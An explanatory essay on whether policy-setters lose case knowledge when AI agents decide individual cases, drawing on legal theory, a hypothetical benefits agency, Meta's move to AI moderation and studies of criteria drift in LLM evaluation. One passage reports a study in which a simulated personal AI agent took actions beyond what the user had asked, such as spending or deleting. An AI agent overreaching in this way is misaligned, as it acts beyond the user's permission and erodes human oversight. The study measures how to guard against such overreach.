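# Loss of case knowledge among policy-setters who no longer decide individual cases

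## What is case knowledge, and how do policy-setters lose it?

Case knowledge is what a person learns from deciding individual cases under a rule: which kinds of case occur, how to judge them, and where the rule fits badly. Benefit officers, judges and content moderators gain it through their ordinary work. Organisations use it when they revise their rules, because the people who write the rules either used to decide cases themselves or can ask colleagues who still do.

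Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, define AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals by acting on their own, with little human oversight. Once agents decide the cases and people only write the policy, nobody in the organisation needs to decide a case again. The policy-setters, who write and revise the rules, may then lose the case knowledge that good rules depend on without noticing.

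### Directing by decision and directing by policy

Under decision-level direction, a person decides each case or approves each decision before it takes effect. Under policy-level direction, the person sets rules, goals and limits, while others or machines decide each case. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between real-time and systemic oversight of AI systems. In real-time oversight, a person overrides individual outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people monitor the system across many tasks, often through aggregate figures over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign it to prevent later harm.

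The more cases a set of rules settles, the more it amounts to policy-level direction. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day of 18 actions by a personal AI agent, seven of them outside what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action as it came up, others had a model review the actions, and the rest set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. These rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left them to decide each of those actions individually. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who reviewed every action themselves, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went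 through.

Yan's participants managed email and purchases over one simulated day, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an agency's rule-writers forget over years. It does show that people with a policy in force may still be deciding most cases themselves. Loss of case knowledge is a concern only where the rules settle cases without a person.

### The three parts of case knowledge

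Suppose an agency receives 200,000 hardship claims a year from people who cannot pay for rent, heating or food. Forty caseworkers used to decide them, 5,000 each. AI agents now decide every claim under a written policy, which five former caseworkers keep up to date. The policy denies help to anyone with savings above a set limit. About one claim in 2,000, or 100 a year, comes from someone whose savings exceed the limit but who cannot reach the money because it is in a joint account that a former partner controls.

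Caseworkers used to see an average of two or three of these blocked-account claims a year each. If claims reach caseworkers at random, about three of the forty see none in a given year, but nearly all see at least one over two years. The five who now maintain the policy used to see about a dozen a year between them and now see none.

Part of what those caseworkers knew was the case mix, meaning which kinds of cases arrive and how often. If three blocked accounts turn up a year, the agency can deal with each by hand, but if ten thousand do, the savings limit itself probably needs rewriting. A policy-setter who understands the kind of case but misjudges how often it occurs will still write a poor rule.

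A person could know every kind of claim and still be unable to tell a genuine one from a false one. Someone has to judge, from bank statements and a phone call, whether a claimant truly cannot get at the money. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer must have the relevant cues, notice them, and interpret them. They list experience among the things that shape the interpretation.

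Case knowledge also includes seeing where a rule defeats its purpose. The savings limit is meant to reserve the money for people with no other means, but here it excludes such people. This is a hard case, one where the rule gives no clear answer or an answer that seems wrong. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called the police officers, teachers and caseworkers who meet such cases first "street-level bureaucrats". As Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) explain Lipsky's idea of discretion in *Street–Level Algorithms*, these officials sometimes decline to apply a policy exactly as written because doing so would work against the organisation's goal. They can also misjudge when to do this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) explains that discretion lets officials adapt to novel or ambiguous situations but also allows biased or arbitrary treatment.

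Alkhatib and Bernstein describe how hard cases reshaped a rule at Facebook. In 2008 mothers protested when the company used its nudity ban against pictures of them breastfeeding, and it changed the policy to allow such pictures. Moderators then encountered pictures that the exception did not address, such as a baby at the breast but not eating, or an older child, an adult or an animal at the breast. Because the pictures kept coming, the moderation team had to debate what the exception was for. This is one episode at one company, and it shows only that cases can expose gaps in a rule. It is harder to say whether the resulting rule was better than one a careful drafter could have written without seeing these cases.

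*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel and Das, 2026) models the same behaviour mathematically. An official follows a default policy through T periods and may override it at most K times. The official overrides only when the gain from doing so exceeds a threshold, which changes with the state of the problem. Under fairly general assumptions about how the gains are distributed, the rate of overriding depends on the shape of that distribution, not on the size of the gains. Pokharel and Das compare the model with data from a homelessness service. Their result seems to imply, though this is an inference, that if every blocked-account claimant stood to gain twice as much from an override, the number of overrides would stay the same. A count of overrides is therefore a poor guide for policy-setters, and somebody has to look at the cases to see how badly a rule fits.

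### The worry as a chain of claims

People often state the worry in one breath, as if it were a single thought. It contains at least six claims:

1. Deciding cases makes people better at writing the rules for those cases.
2. Delegation to AI agents ends the deciding.
3. Without the deciding, case knowledge fades.
4. Nothing else supplies it.
5. The rules get worse as a result.
6. The policy-setters cannot tell that the rules have got worse.

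Each of the six claims needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does little to support the others. A study of pilots who lose manual skill on autopilot is relevant to whether case knowledge fades, but not to whether a savings limit gets worse. If each claim had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, there would be only about a one in four chance that all six were true. The claims are surely not independent, so this is not an estimate, but it is a reason to check each step of a plausible story.

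To test whether deciding cases helps people write better rules, one would compare rules written by people who had done the casework with rules written by people who had not. Whether people stop deciding cases after delegating them to an AI system varies by organisation. Many keep some form of escalation, in which the system passes some cases to a person, so people decide fewer cases rather than none.

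The claim that case knowledge fades has the longest research history, going back at least to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation. Fading covers two processes. The five former caseworkers may forget how to judge a blocked account. They may also accurately remember a mix of cases that no longer exists, because a new lender or a change in the law has brought in kinds of claims they never saw. Practice would slow the forgetting, but only fresh cases would update their knowledge of the mix.

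The claim that nothing else supplies case knowledge is the easiest of the six to refute, since a single adequate substitute would do so. Possible substitutes include appeals, complaints, statistics and summaries by a second AI system. Evidence that the rules are getting worse has to concern the rules themselves. AI agents may apply a bad savings limit more accurately than forty tired caseworkers did, in which case the agency's error rate would improve while its policy got worse. The last claim, that policy-setters can't see the rules getting worse, determines how serious the others are. If they could see it, the agency could put people back on casework and repair the damage, at some cost.

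### A documented case: content moderation at Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs an operation close to the invented one. It has paid outside firms such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), and is now moving much of that work to tools that run on large language models. According to Meta's own *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), expert teams write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and keep the highest-stakes decisions, such as final appeals against disabled accounts, while AI systems do the enforcement at scale. Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and switches to a system only when it has consistently beaten the existing methods.

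Language models already replace half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. In the company's internal tests, the models made 13 per cent fewer errors than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Critics inside Meta said that the rollout was too fast, that harmless posts were blocked, and that there were too few measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

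The test results show how well the models apply Meta's current policy, but not whether the policy will stay good. The models were trained partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in appeals, so the new system draws on a supply of human casework. The results also don't show whether the system will use up that supply.

Meta only partly fits the chain of claims. People there still decide some appeals and high-stakes cases, and the company plans to strengthen its specialised team of experts in applying the standards. Some of the reviewers it is replacing worked for contractors, while Meta's own experts wrote the policy. Where the two groups were separate, the policy-setters have less casework of their own to lose, but they do lose reviewers they could have learned from.

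### Delegating to staff and delegating to AI

Managers have always delegated cases to staff, which moves the case knowledge to other people in the organisation. The head of an agency with forty caseworkers decides no claims and may have lost their own case knowledge years ago, but the caseworkers handled all hundred blocked-account claims between them. They could complain to each other about the savings limit, bend it, or write to the policy team, and the policy team could ask them about it. When AI agents take the cases, there may be no person who has this knowledge.

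The staff were also the source of new policy-setters. The agency's five policy-setters are former caseworkers, and while the forty staff were at work, the agency could replace any of the five who retired with someone who had decided thousands of claims. After the handover there is nobody with that experience to promote. Within a working lifetime, policy passes to people who have never decided a claim, even if none of the original five forgets anything. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues more generally that an organisation that replaces experienced people with AI loses the ability to diagnose new kinds of failure and to train the next practitioners, and often finds out only when something breaks. The paper's example is AI-assisted software development, and it is better read as an account of how the loss could happen than as a measurement of it.

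Computers began reducing the number of officials who deal with individual clients well before AI agents did. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described large public agencies where these officials had vanished in some areas, leaving system analysts and software designers as the key actors. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reports the same shift of discretion from large numbers of officials to a few designers and data analysts. With conventional software, a designer still had to choose the outcome for each kind of case they foresaw. An AI agent working from a written policy also decides kinds of cases that nobody foresaw, and nobody has to make or see that choice.

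Alkhatib and Bernstein argued in 2019 that a human official who meets a novel case rethinks the rule before deciding, whereas an algorithm can at best adjust afterwards, once someone has corrected it. They were writing about systems whose training had fixed their boundaries in advance. Current language models can reason about an odd case before they decide it, so the contrast no longer holds in that form. But a caseworker who works out what to do about a blocked account remembers it and tells others, while an AI agent's reasoning about the same claim goes into a log.

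One argument for relying on the log is that it would hold written reasons for all 200,000 decisions, far more than forty people can remember, and policy-setters could search it. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a design problem. Organisations keep their knowledge in software, documents and people's unwritten expertise, and must now store it so that both people and AI systems can access it. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes a system for sharing such unwritten knowledge through AI agents, is more cautious. According to *Hivemind*, an AI system's memory of its work with people keeps only residues of what they know, and it cannot capture bodily skills or knowledge that a group holds collectively.

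Reading the log would probably restore some parts of case knowledge better than others. It could show policy-setters the case mix, if somebody sorts it the right way. An AI agent that refused the blocked-account claims will have filed them under "savings above limit" with every other refusal on that ground. To find them, a policy-setter would need either some prior idea that such claims exist or a second system that groups refusals by circumstance. Judging is harder to recover by reading. The log would show policy-setters what the AI agent concluded about each claimant and why, but they would not have reached a conclusion of their own and then learned it was wrong.

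## Do judges and officials who decide cases make better rules?

The concern about policy-setters who no longer decide cases assumes that deciding cases makes people better at writing the rules for them. If that is wrong, an agency loses little when its policy-setters stop deciding cases. Judges are useful to examine because in some legal systems they do both jobs at once. In England, the United States and elsewhere, judges have built up a body of rules called the common law by settling disputes and giving reasons that later courts follow. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether this is a good way to make rules.

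### The argument for deciding first

In 1870 Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". A judge can see what a proposed rule would do to the two parties in front of her, whereas a drafter has to guess. American federal courts still refuse to rule on abstract questions, and the Supreme Court has defended this partly by arguing that concrete facts help judges appreciate the consequences of their decisions.

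The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why rule-makers can't guess every case in advance. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. The ban plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances, and because the drafters did not think of the toy car, they never decided how to weigh quiet in the park against children's play. Whoever decides the toy car case has to make that choice, which makes the rule's aim more definite. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way rules leave such cases unsettled.

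The drafters of the hardship agency's savings limit were in the same position, because they had not considered whether savings count as means when a former partner controls the account.

Hart's argument is a good reason for someone to keep seeing new cases, but it doesn't show that the person who sees a case will write a good rule for all the others.

### How one case bends a rule

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) that judges predictably make worse rules when they make them while deciding disputes. Holmes had warned in a 1904 dissent that "great cases like hard cases make bad law", referring to unusual cases that aroused overwhelming public interest. Schauer thinks ordinary cases can make bad law too.

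Whoever writes a rule has to estimate what the future cases it governs will be like. The judge has one of them in front of her in full detail and has to imagine the rest. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. Someone who buys insurance the week after a hurricane, for example, will overestimate the chance of another in the next ten years. In the same way, the judge takes the case in front of her to be typical. She may then judge whether other cases belong to the same class by how closely they resemble this one, which Tversky and Kahneman called representativeness.

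Knowing about the problem helps only a little, because people who start from a particular number or example adjust away from it too little, even after a warning. This habit, called anchoring, is why car dealers like to name the first price. Similarly, a judge who knows that her case is unusual will still imagine other cases as more like it than they are.

The judge also has to decide the case before her. Schauer suspects that the duty to do right by the two parties narrows her attention, much as pilots concentrating on the controls can miss another aircraft in plain view. On his account, she ends up announcing the rule that most directly gives the right answer in this case, although it will give wrong answers in later cases.

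The same thing could happen at the hardship agency. A caseworker who also writes policy meets a woman whose former partner has locked her out of their joint account, and rewrites the rule so that savings do not count if the claimant says they cannot access them. If 20,000 claims a year fail because of savings, and one in twenty of those claimants would falsely say this, the new rule would help the 100 people with blocked accounts and about 1,000 others who could have used their own money.

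Schauer's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1964. The city commissioner in charge of the police in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders that contained small factual errors, and a jury had awarded him $500,000. The court ruled that a public official who sues for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. No other country adopted this rule in the next forty years. Schauer says the same justices would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had started from a more typical case, such as a local paper accusing an official of taking money, though he does not say that the rule they wrote is wrong.

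He has a similar complaint about *Kumho Tire*, a 1999 decision on which expert witnesses courts should admit. The expert blamed a tyre's maker, although the owner had driven the tyre bald and repaired it badly several times. The court wrote a rule well suited to bogus experts, without data on how many experts are bogus.

Schauer admits that he may have chosen his examples because they were vivid, and he uses them to show only that the distortion can happen, not how often it does. His argument that cases do more harm than good therefore depends on the psychological experiments. He grants that last week's hurricane carries some information about hurricanes, but he argues that people in the experiments had such information and still made mistakes, so the experiments already measure the net effect.

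That reasoning covers only part of what a person learns from a case. The experiments on availability mostly concern people's estimates of how often something happens, so they are good evidence that a single case misleads people about the case mix. But the official in Hart's park learns that a kind of case exists and has to work out what the rule is for. Experiments about frequency don't measure the value of either.

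*Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006), the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski's reply to Schauer, describes an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon that bears more directly on rule-making. They asked people to decide whether a man was liable for an allegedly defamatory message on an internet bulletin board. The answer depended partly on whether such a board is like a newspaper, which would give the man more protection. Some participants read that he was a good person and others that he was a bad one. Those who liked him tended to find in his favour, and they also became more likely to think that a bulletin board is like a newspaper, although his character has no bearing on that general question. If judges reason the same way, sympathy for one party can change the rule they apply to later cases.

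### Whether later cases repair the rule

Defenders of the common law argue that a court can correct a bad rule when the next case comes along. Lord Mansfield said in the eighteenth century that the common law "works itself pure". Schauer replies that the cases that reach court are the wrong ones for correcting rules. People mostly go to trial when both sides think they might win, so they tend to settle the cases that a rule decides clearly, even if it decides them badly. A mistaken rule can therefore last because few people challenge it.

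Good rules have the opposite problem. A rule that gives the right result 99 per cent of the time is usually a very good one, but if only the other 1 per cent of cases reach court, judges will think it needs changing. At the hardship agency, such a rule would still produce 2,000 wrong decisions a year, and a reviewer who saw only those would see it fail every time.

This criticism applies more to judges than to caseworkers. A caseworker decides whatever arrives, and most of it is routine. Her cases leave some people out too, since those who know about the savings limit may never apply, but the cases aren't selected because someone disputed them. So even if Schauer is right that appeal judges get a distorted view of the world, the forty caseworkers may have had a fairly good one.

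In *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006), another reply to Schauer, Emily Sherwin argues that judges see more than the case in front of them. Before deciding, a common-law judge has to read earlier decisions to see whether any of them binds her. If she is tempted to change a rule because it works badly in the current case, she will usually find at least one earlier dispute in which it worked well. If she finds no binding decision, she looks for similar cases, and so writes her new rule with a wider range of facts in mind.

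Sherwin's example is a quarrel over a cave between the owner of the land above it and the owner of its entrance. Earlier courts had given underground minerals to whoever owned the surface, so the judge gives that person the cave as well. Sherwin does not think the likeness between caves and minerals justifies this decision, but a rule that everything underground belongs to the surface owner could. Such a rule is simple to apply and avoids disputes. The analogy is useful because the judge had to read a number of cases to find it.

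Holyoak and Simon's result seems to count against this view, because their participants' sympathies altered the analogy itself. But those participants had one analogy to consider and did not search through dozens of decided cases. Sherwin says she has no data, and she accepts Schauer's basic point that settling a live dispute distorts rules more often than it improves them. She also thinks the remedy depends on habit. Following old decisions sometimes means reaching a result the judge believes is wrong, so judges who thought hard about the practice might give it up.

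Policy-setters at an agency have no such habit. They don't have to read a hundred ordinary decisions before they change the savings limit, although the agency could require it.

An experiment by Cass Sunstein and colleagues, which Rachlinski also describes, supports the idea that seeing several cases together helps. They asked people to set punitive damages (money a court awards to punish) for an outrageous fraud and for reckless conduct that had injured someone. People who saw only the fraud set higher damages than people who saw only the injury, but people who saw both set higher damages for the injury. The fraud was extreme compared with other frauds, while the injury case looked fairly ordinary for its kind, so people had to see the two side by side to be reminded that they think physical harm is worse.

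Rachlinski adds that a legal system contains many courts, which see the same problem from different sides. A legislature that considers banning low introductory rates on credit cards sees consumers asking for protection at the expense of lenders. Courts see that too, when a consumer sues, but they also see lenders suing to collect what a customer agreed to pay. Over time lawyers and judges can compare different courts' rules and drop the bad ones. Rachlinski also argues that people who meet the same issue again and again are good at spotting patterns in it, which has let courts sort varied cases into simple categories. For example, products can hurt people in countless ways, but American courts sort all the claims into faulty manufacture, faulty design and failure to warn.

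### What each way of making rules hides

Rachlinski argues more broadly that people reason differently about the same problem depending on how they encounter it. He illustrates this with a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, F, 3 and 8, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the two cards you must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its back. Most people choose E and 3, but the right answer is E and 8, because a vowel on the back of the 8 would break the rule and nothing on the back of the 3 could.

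Now suppose that four people are sitting in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking cola, one is 25 and one is 16. To enforce a minimum drinking age of 21, you need to check only the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. This problem has the same logical form as the abstract one, but in the research that Rachlinski cites, about three-quarters of people solved it and fewer than a quarter solved the abstract version.

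The puzzle gives some support to Holmes and Hart, since people are better at finding where a rule fails when they can picture someone breaking it. But nobody in the experiment had to decide a real case, and a policy-setter could get the same benefit from a well-chosen invented example. Rachlinski concludes only that the setting matters, and says that this favours neither courts nor legislatures.

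No court has ever set a fixed cap on what an injured person can recover, but American state legislatures often do. A judge would have to tell a particular patient that her losses exceed the maximum, while legislators look at total costs and budgets and never meet her. Rachlinski thinks that political pressure and the different duties of the two bodies explain much of this difference, so the caps are not clear evidence about how people think. Still, the savings limit is a similar rule, and someone who works from totals would understandably find it natural.

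Seeing the individual can also mislead. Rachlinski cites a study in which people set compensation for a pilot who survived a plane crash in the Yukon and then died of cold as he walked towards a town. They awarded more if he had almost reached it. It was easier to imagine that he might have lived, but his life was worth the same and those responsible for the crash were no more to blame. A legislature writing a compensation scheme would not base awards on how close the victim came to safety.

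Rachlinski concludes that legislatures are better at handling slow, long-standing problems that require weighing a lot of data, such as the harm from tobacco, while courts are better at handling sudden disasters because they have long practice in sorting accidents by their underlying causes. In practice, roughly the reverse usually happens. He bases this conclusion on psychology alone, and acknowledges that political influence may make legislatures a poor choice even for tobacco.

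### When a hard case makes a bad rule

The saying that hard cases make bad law describes a court that bends a sound rule to spare one person. Shahshahani (2021), in *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, built a mathematical model to find out when the saying holds. "Hard" can mean three things here. A case may involve a special hardship, a relevant fact that the rule cannot take into account. It may be important, so that people care a great deal about the result. Or it may be close, so that slightly different facts would have changed the outcome.

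When the model is applied to the hardship agency, each claimant has a level of savings and a level of need, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally likely. Ideally the agency would help whenever need is greater than savings. But need is too difficult to define in a rule, so the agency can only set a savings limit, r, and help everyone below it. It then wrongly pays people below r whose need is smaller than their savings, who make up r²/2 of all claimants. It also wrongly refuses people above r whose need is greater than their savings, who make up (1 − r)²/2. The total error is smallest when r is 0.5, and even then the agency gets a quarter of its claims wrong.

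The official, who is deciding one claim and setting the rule at the same time, chooses r to make the following as large as possible:

−|r − 0.5| + e

The official gains e only if this claimant gets the right result, so e stands for how important the case is. For example, a claimant with savings of 0.6 and need of 0.9 ought to get help but is over the limit. The official loses 0.1 by raising the limit to 0.6, so the official will raise it if e is more than 0.1. The agency will then get 26 per cent of claims wrong instead of 25.

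A claimant with savings of 0.9 and need of 0.95 ought to get help too, but the limit would have to rise to 0.9, at a cost of 0.4. The official would raise it that far only for a very important case, and the agency would then get 41 per cent of claims wrong.

Shahshahani proves the general results that these examples illustrate. If the rule can take every relevant fact into account, no case distorts it, however important or close. Where there is a special hardship, important cases and close cases are more likely to produce a bad rule. But a close case that distorts the rule does less damage than a clear one, because the official has to move the limit only a little.

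The model assumes that the official already knows that 0.5 is the best limit, so it leaves out learning. Shahshahani discusses what happens without that assumption. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court refused to compensate a coach driver injured by a defective coach, because the coach's supplier had no contract with him. One judge admitted that this was a hardship but said that it should not influence the court. Modern courts take the driver's side. Shahshahani suggests that later judges may have dropped the old rule partly because they kept seeing in such cases what it left out. A hard case can therefore either distract an official from the best rule or reveal a flaw in the current one, and the official may not know which.

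When a rule is too harsh on a party, a judge can leave the rule alone and make an exception. English law long had a separate body of doctrine, called equity, that let judges do this. The usual defence of equity is that it protects the party who gets the exception. Shahshahani argues that it also protects everyone else, because a court that can grant an exception has less reason to change the rule itself.

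Caseworkers who quietly made exceptions to the savings limit for someone with a blocked account were doing something similar. If AI agents apply the limit exactly and nobody can grant exceptions, policy-setters who hear about a blocked account must either refuse that person or change the rule for 200,000 people.

### Rules that people write in advance

Schauer later extended his criticism of judges to policy-setters who write rules without deciding cases. In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) argue that legislatures and agencies increasingly write rules in response to a few notorious events. They cite the many American laws named after victims, such as Megan's Law on registering sex offenders. The Brady Law on gun control is named after President Reagan's press secretary, whom a gunman wounded while trying to kill the president. Gun control mostly aims at professional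 criminals and domestic violence, which are very different from that shooting.

A notorious case can change what people do without any new rule. Restaurant owners heard about the large verdict against McDonald's over a customer's coffee burns, but not about the claims that courts dismissed or the billions of hot drinks that people buy each year without injury. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee got cooler all over America, though they give no measurements.

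Rachlinski's example shows how a notorious case can prompt a law and also spoil its details. In the late 1970s, chemical waste leaked into homes in Love Canal, a Niagara Falls neighbourhood built over an old dump. Congress responded with a law that makes anyone who left waste at a site, and any past or present owner of the land, pay to clean it up, even if they had taken reasonable care. That rule suited Love Canal, where one company that could afford to pay had done the dumping and many families lived on top of the waste.

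At many sites other than Love Canal, some of the responsible companies have gone bankrupt, so the rest pay too much, and cleanup standards meant for a residential street are wasteful on empty land. When the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked environmental problems in 1987, it put hazardous waste sites sixteenth, while the public put chemical waste first. Rachlinski does not blame Congress for acting, since Love Canal may have been needed to draw attention to a real problem. But he argues that Congress fitted the law too closely to one place, much as a statistician can fit an equation so closely to one set of data that it predicts other data poorly.

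The people who bring cases to a rule-maker's attention also affect the rule. Shahshahani models lawyers who choose cases to change the law rather than to help a client. If such a lawyer can refuse only one case and must then take whichever comes next, she improves the law on average, even when her aims are extreme, because she rejects cases that would push the rule to the opposite extreme. With many chances to refuse, she can wait for a case that produces almost exactly the rule she wants. If that rule is far enough from the best one, everyone would be better off with cases chosen at random. A newspaper or campaign group with thousands of refused claimants to choose from is in much the same position as a lawyer with many chances to refuse.

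### A policy-setter without a caseload

The five people who maintain the hardship agency's policy no longer decide claims, but they still hear about some through newspapers, politicians' letters and a complaints file. Suppose the file holds 40 letters this year, ten of them about blocked accounts. The policy-setters could easily conclude that blocked accounts make up a quarter of the claims that go wrong, or even a quarter of all claims, when they actually make up one claim in 2,000. A caseworker would also vividly remember her two or three blocked accounts that year, but she could compare them with the nearly 5,000 other claims she had handled.

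They could also err in the other direction. People whose former partners control their money may be afraid to complain. If so, the file will contain no blocked accounts, and the policy-setters will think the problem has gone away.

Rule-makers who stop deciding cases therefore lose sight of the ordinary ones but are still influenced by the notorious ones. Schauer's criticism of judges doesn't support this arrangement, because he prefers rule-makers that can study large numbers of cases systematically. An agency whose AI agents log every decision could do that better than any court. If policy-setters regularly studied a random sample of the log, Schauer's argument would favour relieving them of casework, but if they read only complaints, they would be relying on an even less representative set of cases than judges do.

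The legal scholars disagree on other points, but they largely agree that useful experience means seeing many cases. Schauer advises courts to put off making a rule until they have seen many examples of a problem. Sherwin would treat a new rule as provisional until it has worked in a significant number of cases, and Rachlinski attributes the courts' best rules to centuries of repetition. The experiment on punitive damages also supports this view. Routine cases matter as much as unusual ones, because rule-makers need them to recognize which cases are unusual.

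Rule-makers probably also benefit from learning what happened after a decision. Holmes's argument depends on judges seeing the effects of their rules, but a judge usually sees only the two parties, and only until the case ends. A caseworker may see the same claimant again three months later, after an eviction. None of these scholars tests whether such knowledge improves the rules people write, or compares rules written by people with and without casework. Experiments that ask people for their criteria before and after they judge examples come closer to testing this, as does the practice of sending appeal judges to sit in trial courts.

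The evidence of harm is stronger, and it concerns the influence of a single vivid case and the pressure to settle it. An agency can reduce both without giving up casework. For example, a policy-setter who sees a claim involving a blocked account can immediately grant it as an exception, and leave the savings limit unchanged until someone has counted the similar claims.

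## Can people write down their criteria before judging cases?

When Schauer worries that a vivid case distorts a rule, he assumes that the rule-maker had a standard before seeing the case. But people may not have one, or may be unable to state it until they have applied it a few times.

The most direct evidence comes from software developers who build products on language models. They can't read everything a model writes, so they write criteria, such as "the answer reveals no medical details", and a second model checks thousands of answers against them. These developers set policy on a small scale, while the second model decides the individual cases.

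### The study that named criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine such developers at work. Each had a set of 100 tweets and up to 40 minutes. A model had picked up to three well-known names from each tweet and described each in a sentence. The developers had to choose a set of checks for the model's answers while thinking aloud. They could ask the researchers' tool to suggest criteria, write their own, or start by marking some answers good or bad.

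Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw an answer that was bad in a way they hadn't thought of. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two developers required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first failed any answer with a single exception, but after seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted the criterion to mean that most of the names were proper nouns. Another developer, who had to rethink a ban on hashtags after seeing answers that listed Nike where the tweet had "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

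Shankar and colleagues used the term criteria drift for the problem that people need criteria to grade answers, but also need to grade answers to find out what their criteria are. They concluded that nobody can settle criteria completely before judging, and they doubted that more time would help, because the developers kept changing their criteria in response to the model's output. They compared the developers to teachers who change a marking scheme as they read more scripts, and to courts, which never finish settling their standards because new cases keep coming.

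Nine people and 40 minutes can't support a conclusion that broad. Most of the nine began with criteria that a model had suggested, so some of the drift may be people getting used to a list they hadn't written. The study also didn't test whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones.

Later studies found similar behaviour in other people and tasks. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners each worked through six grading tasks, and some reworded their criteria while others changed their own verdicts. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes experts who wrote yes-or-no questions about why buyers choose a product. They had to apply the questions before they could measure that one question failed to separate well-known brands from good ones.

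In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), eight specialists checked criteria that a model had derived from the cases. An emergency surgeon scoring simulated casualties added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for a child. The surgeon must have known this for years, so the case was a reminder. Most specialists added or deleted one or two criteria and then rarely went back to the list, although they kept changing how the criteria combined into a score. So a list of criteria can settle within an hour, at least for experts who start from a good draft.

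### What experts write before they see any cases

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria for AI answers to three requests in their field, such as a question about breakfast cereal. Ten people who had used a dietitian or a tutor did the same, as did five language models. All of them first wrote criteria from the request alone, then read three answers and revised or added to their criteria.

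The experts could describe their criteria in considerable detail in advance. One dietitian required a recommended cereal to have less than 20 per cent of the recommended daily amount of added sugar and at least 10 per cent of the fibre and protein. The models' criteria mostly restated the request.

Reading the answers helped the experts notice gaps. One dietitian banned the paleo diet only after an answer had recommended it. But the answers also seemed to draw people's attention to whatever they contained. Before reading them, the dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Criteria about asking the client further questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. After one answer opened with a verdict on the cereal, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should do so. The criteria from experts, clients and models had been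 very different at first, but they became more alike.

The researchers suspect that the answers narrowed people's focus. The falling numbers are weak evidence of this, because the second count covers only new and revised criteria, and a dietitian who had already listed what to ask the client had no reason to list it again. The convergence is better evidence, because the groups had little in common except the three answers they had all just read.

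Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria first and then review the answers slowly, looking for errors and omissions. They haven't tried this. At the hardship agency, it would mean writing down the purpose of the savings limit before opening any files.

### Is drift learning or overfitting?

Szymanski and colleagues also ask whether criteria drift is overfitting, the fault Rachlinski found in the Love Canal law. If the drift instead reflects learning, the revised criteria should work better than the original ones on cases the person has not yet seen. Neither Szymanski's team nor Shankar's tested this.

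The two kinds of drift should probably be treated differently. A developer who adds a criterion after meeting a new kind of bad answer has learned something, provided that kind of answer keeps turning up. The developers who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" are harder to defend. They may have realised the strict version was pointless, or they may have lowered their standard to what the machine could do. Similarly, a policy-setter who reads a thousand refusals by an AI agent could come to see them as normal.

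Some apparent drift is probably just inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings changed much more, and the agreement between a person's two ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers gave about the same importance to qualities such as originality and clarity both times. They had said beforehand how much each quality mattered to them, and their answers predicted their overall ratings well. So people can say what they value when given a list of qualities, even if they judge a particular case inconsistently.

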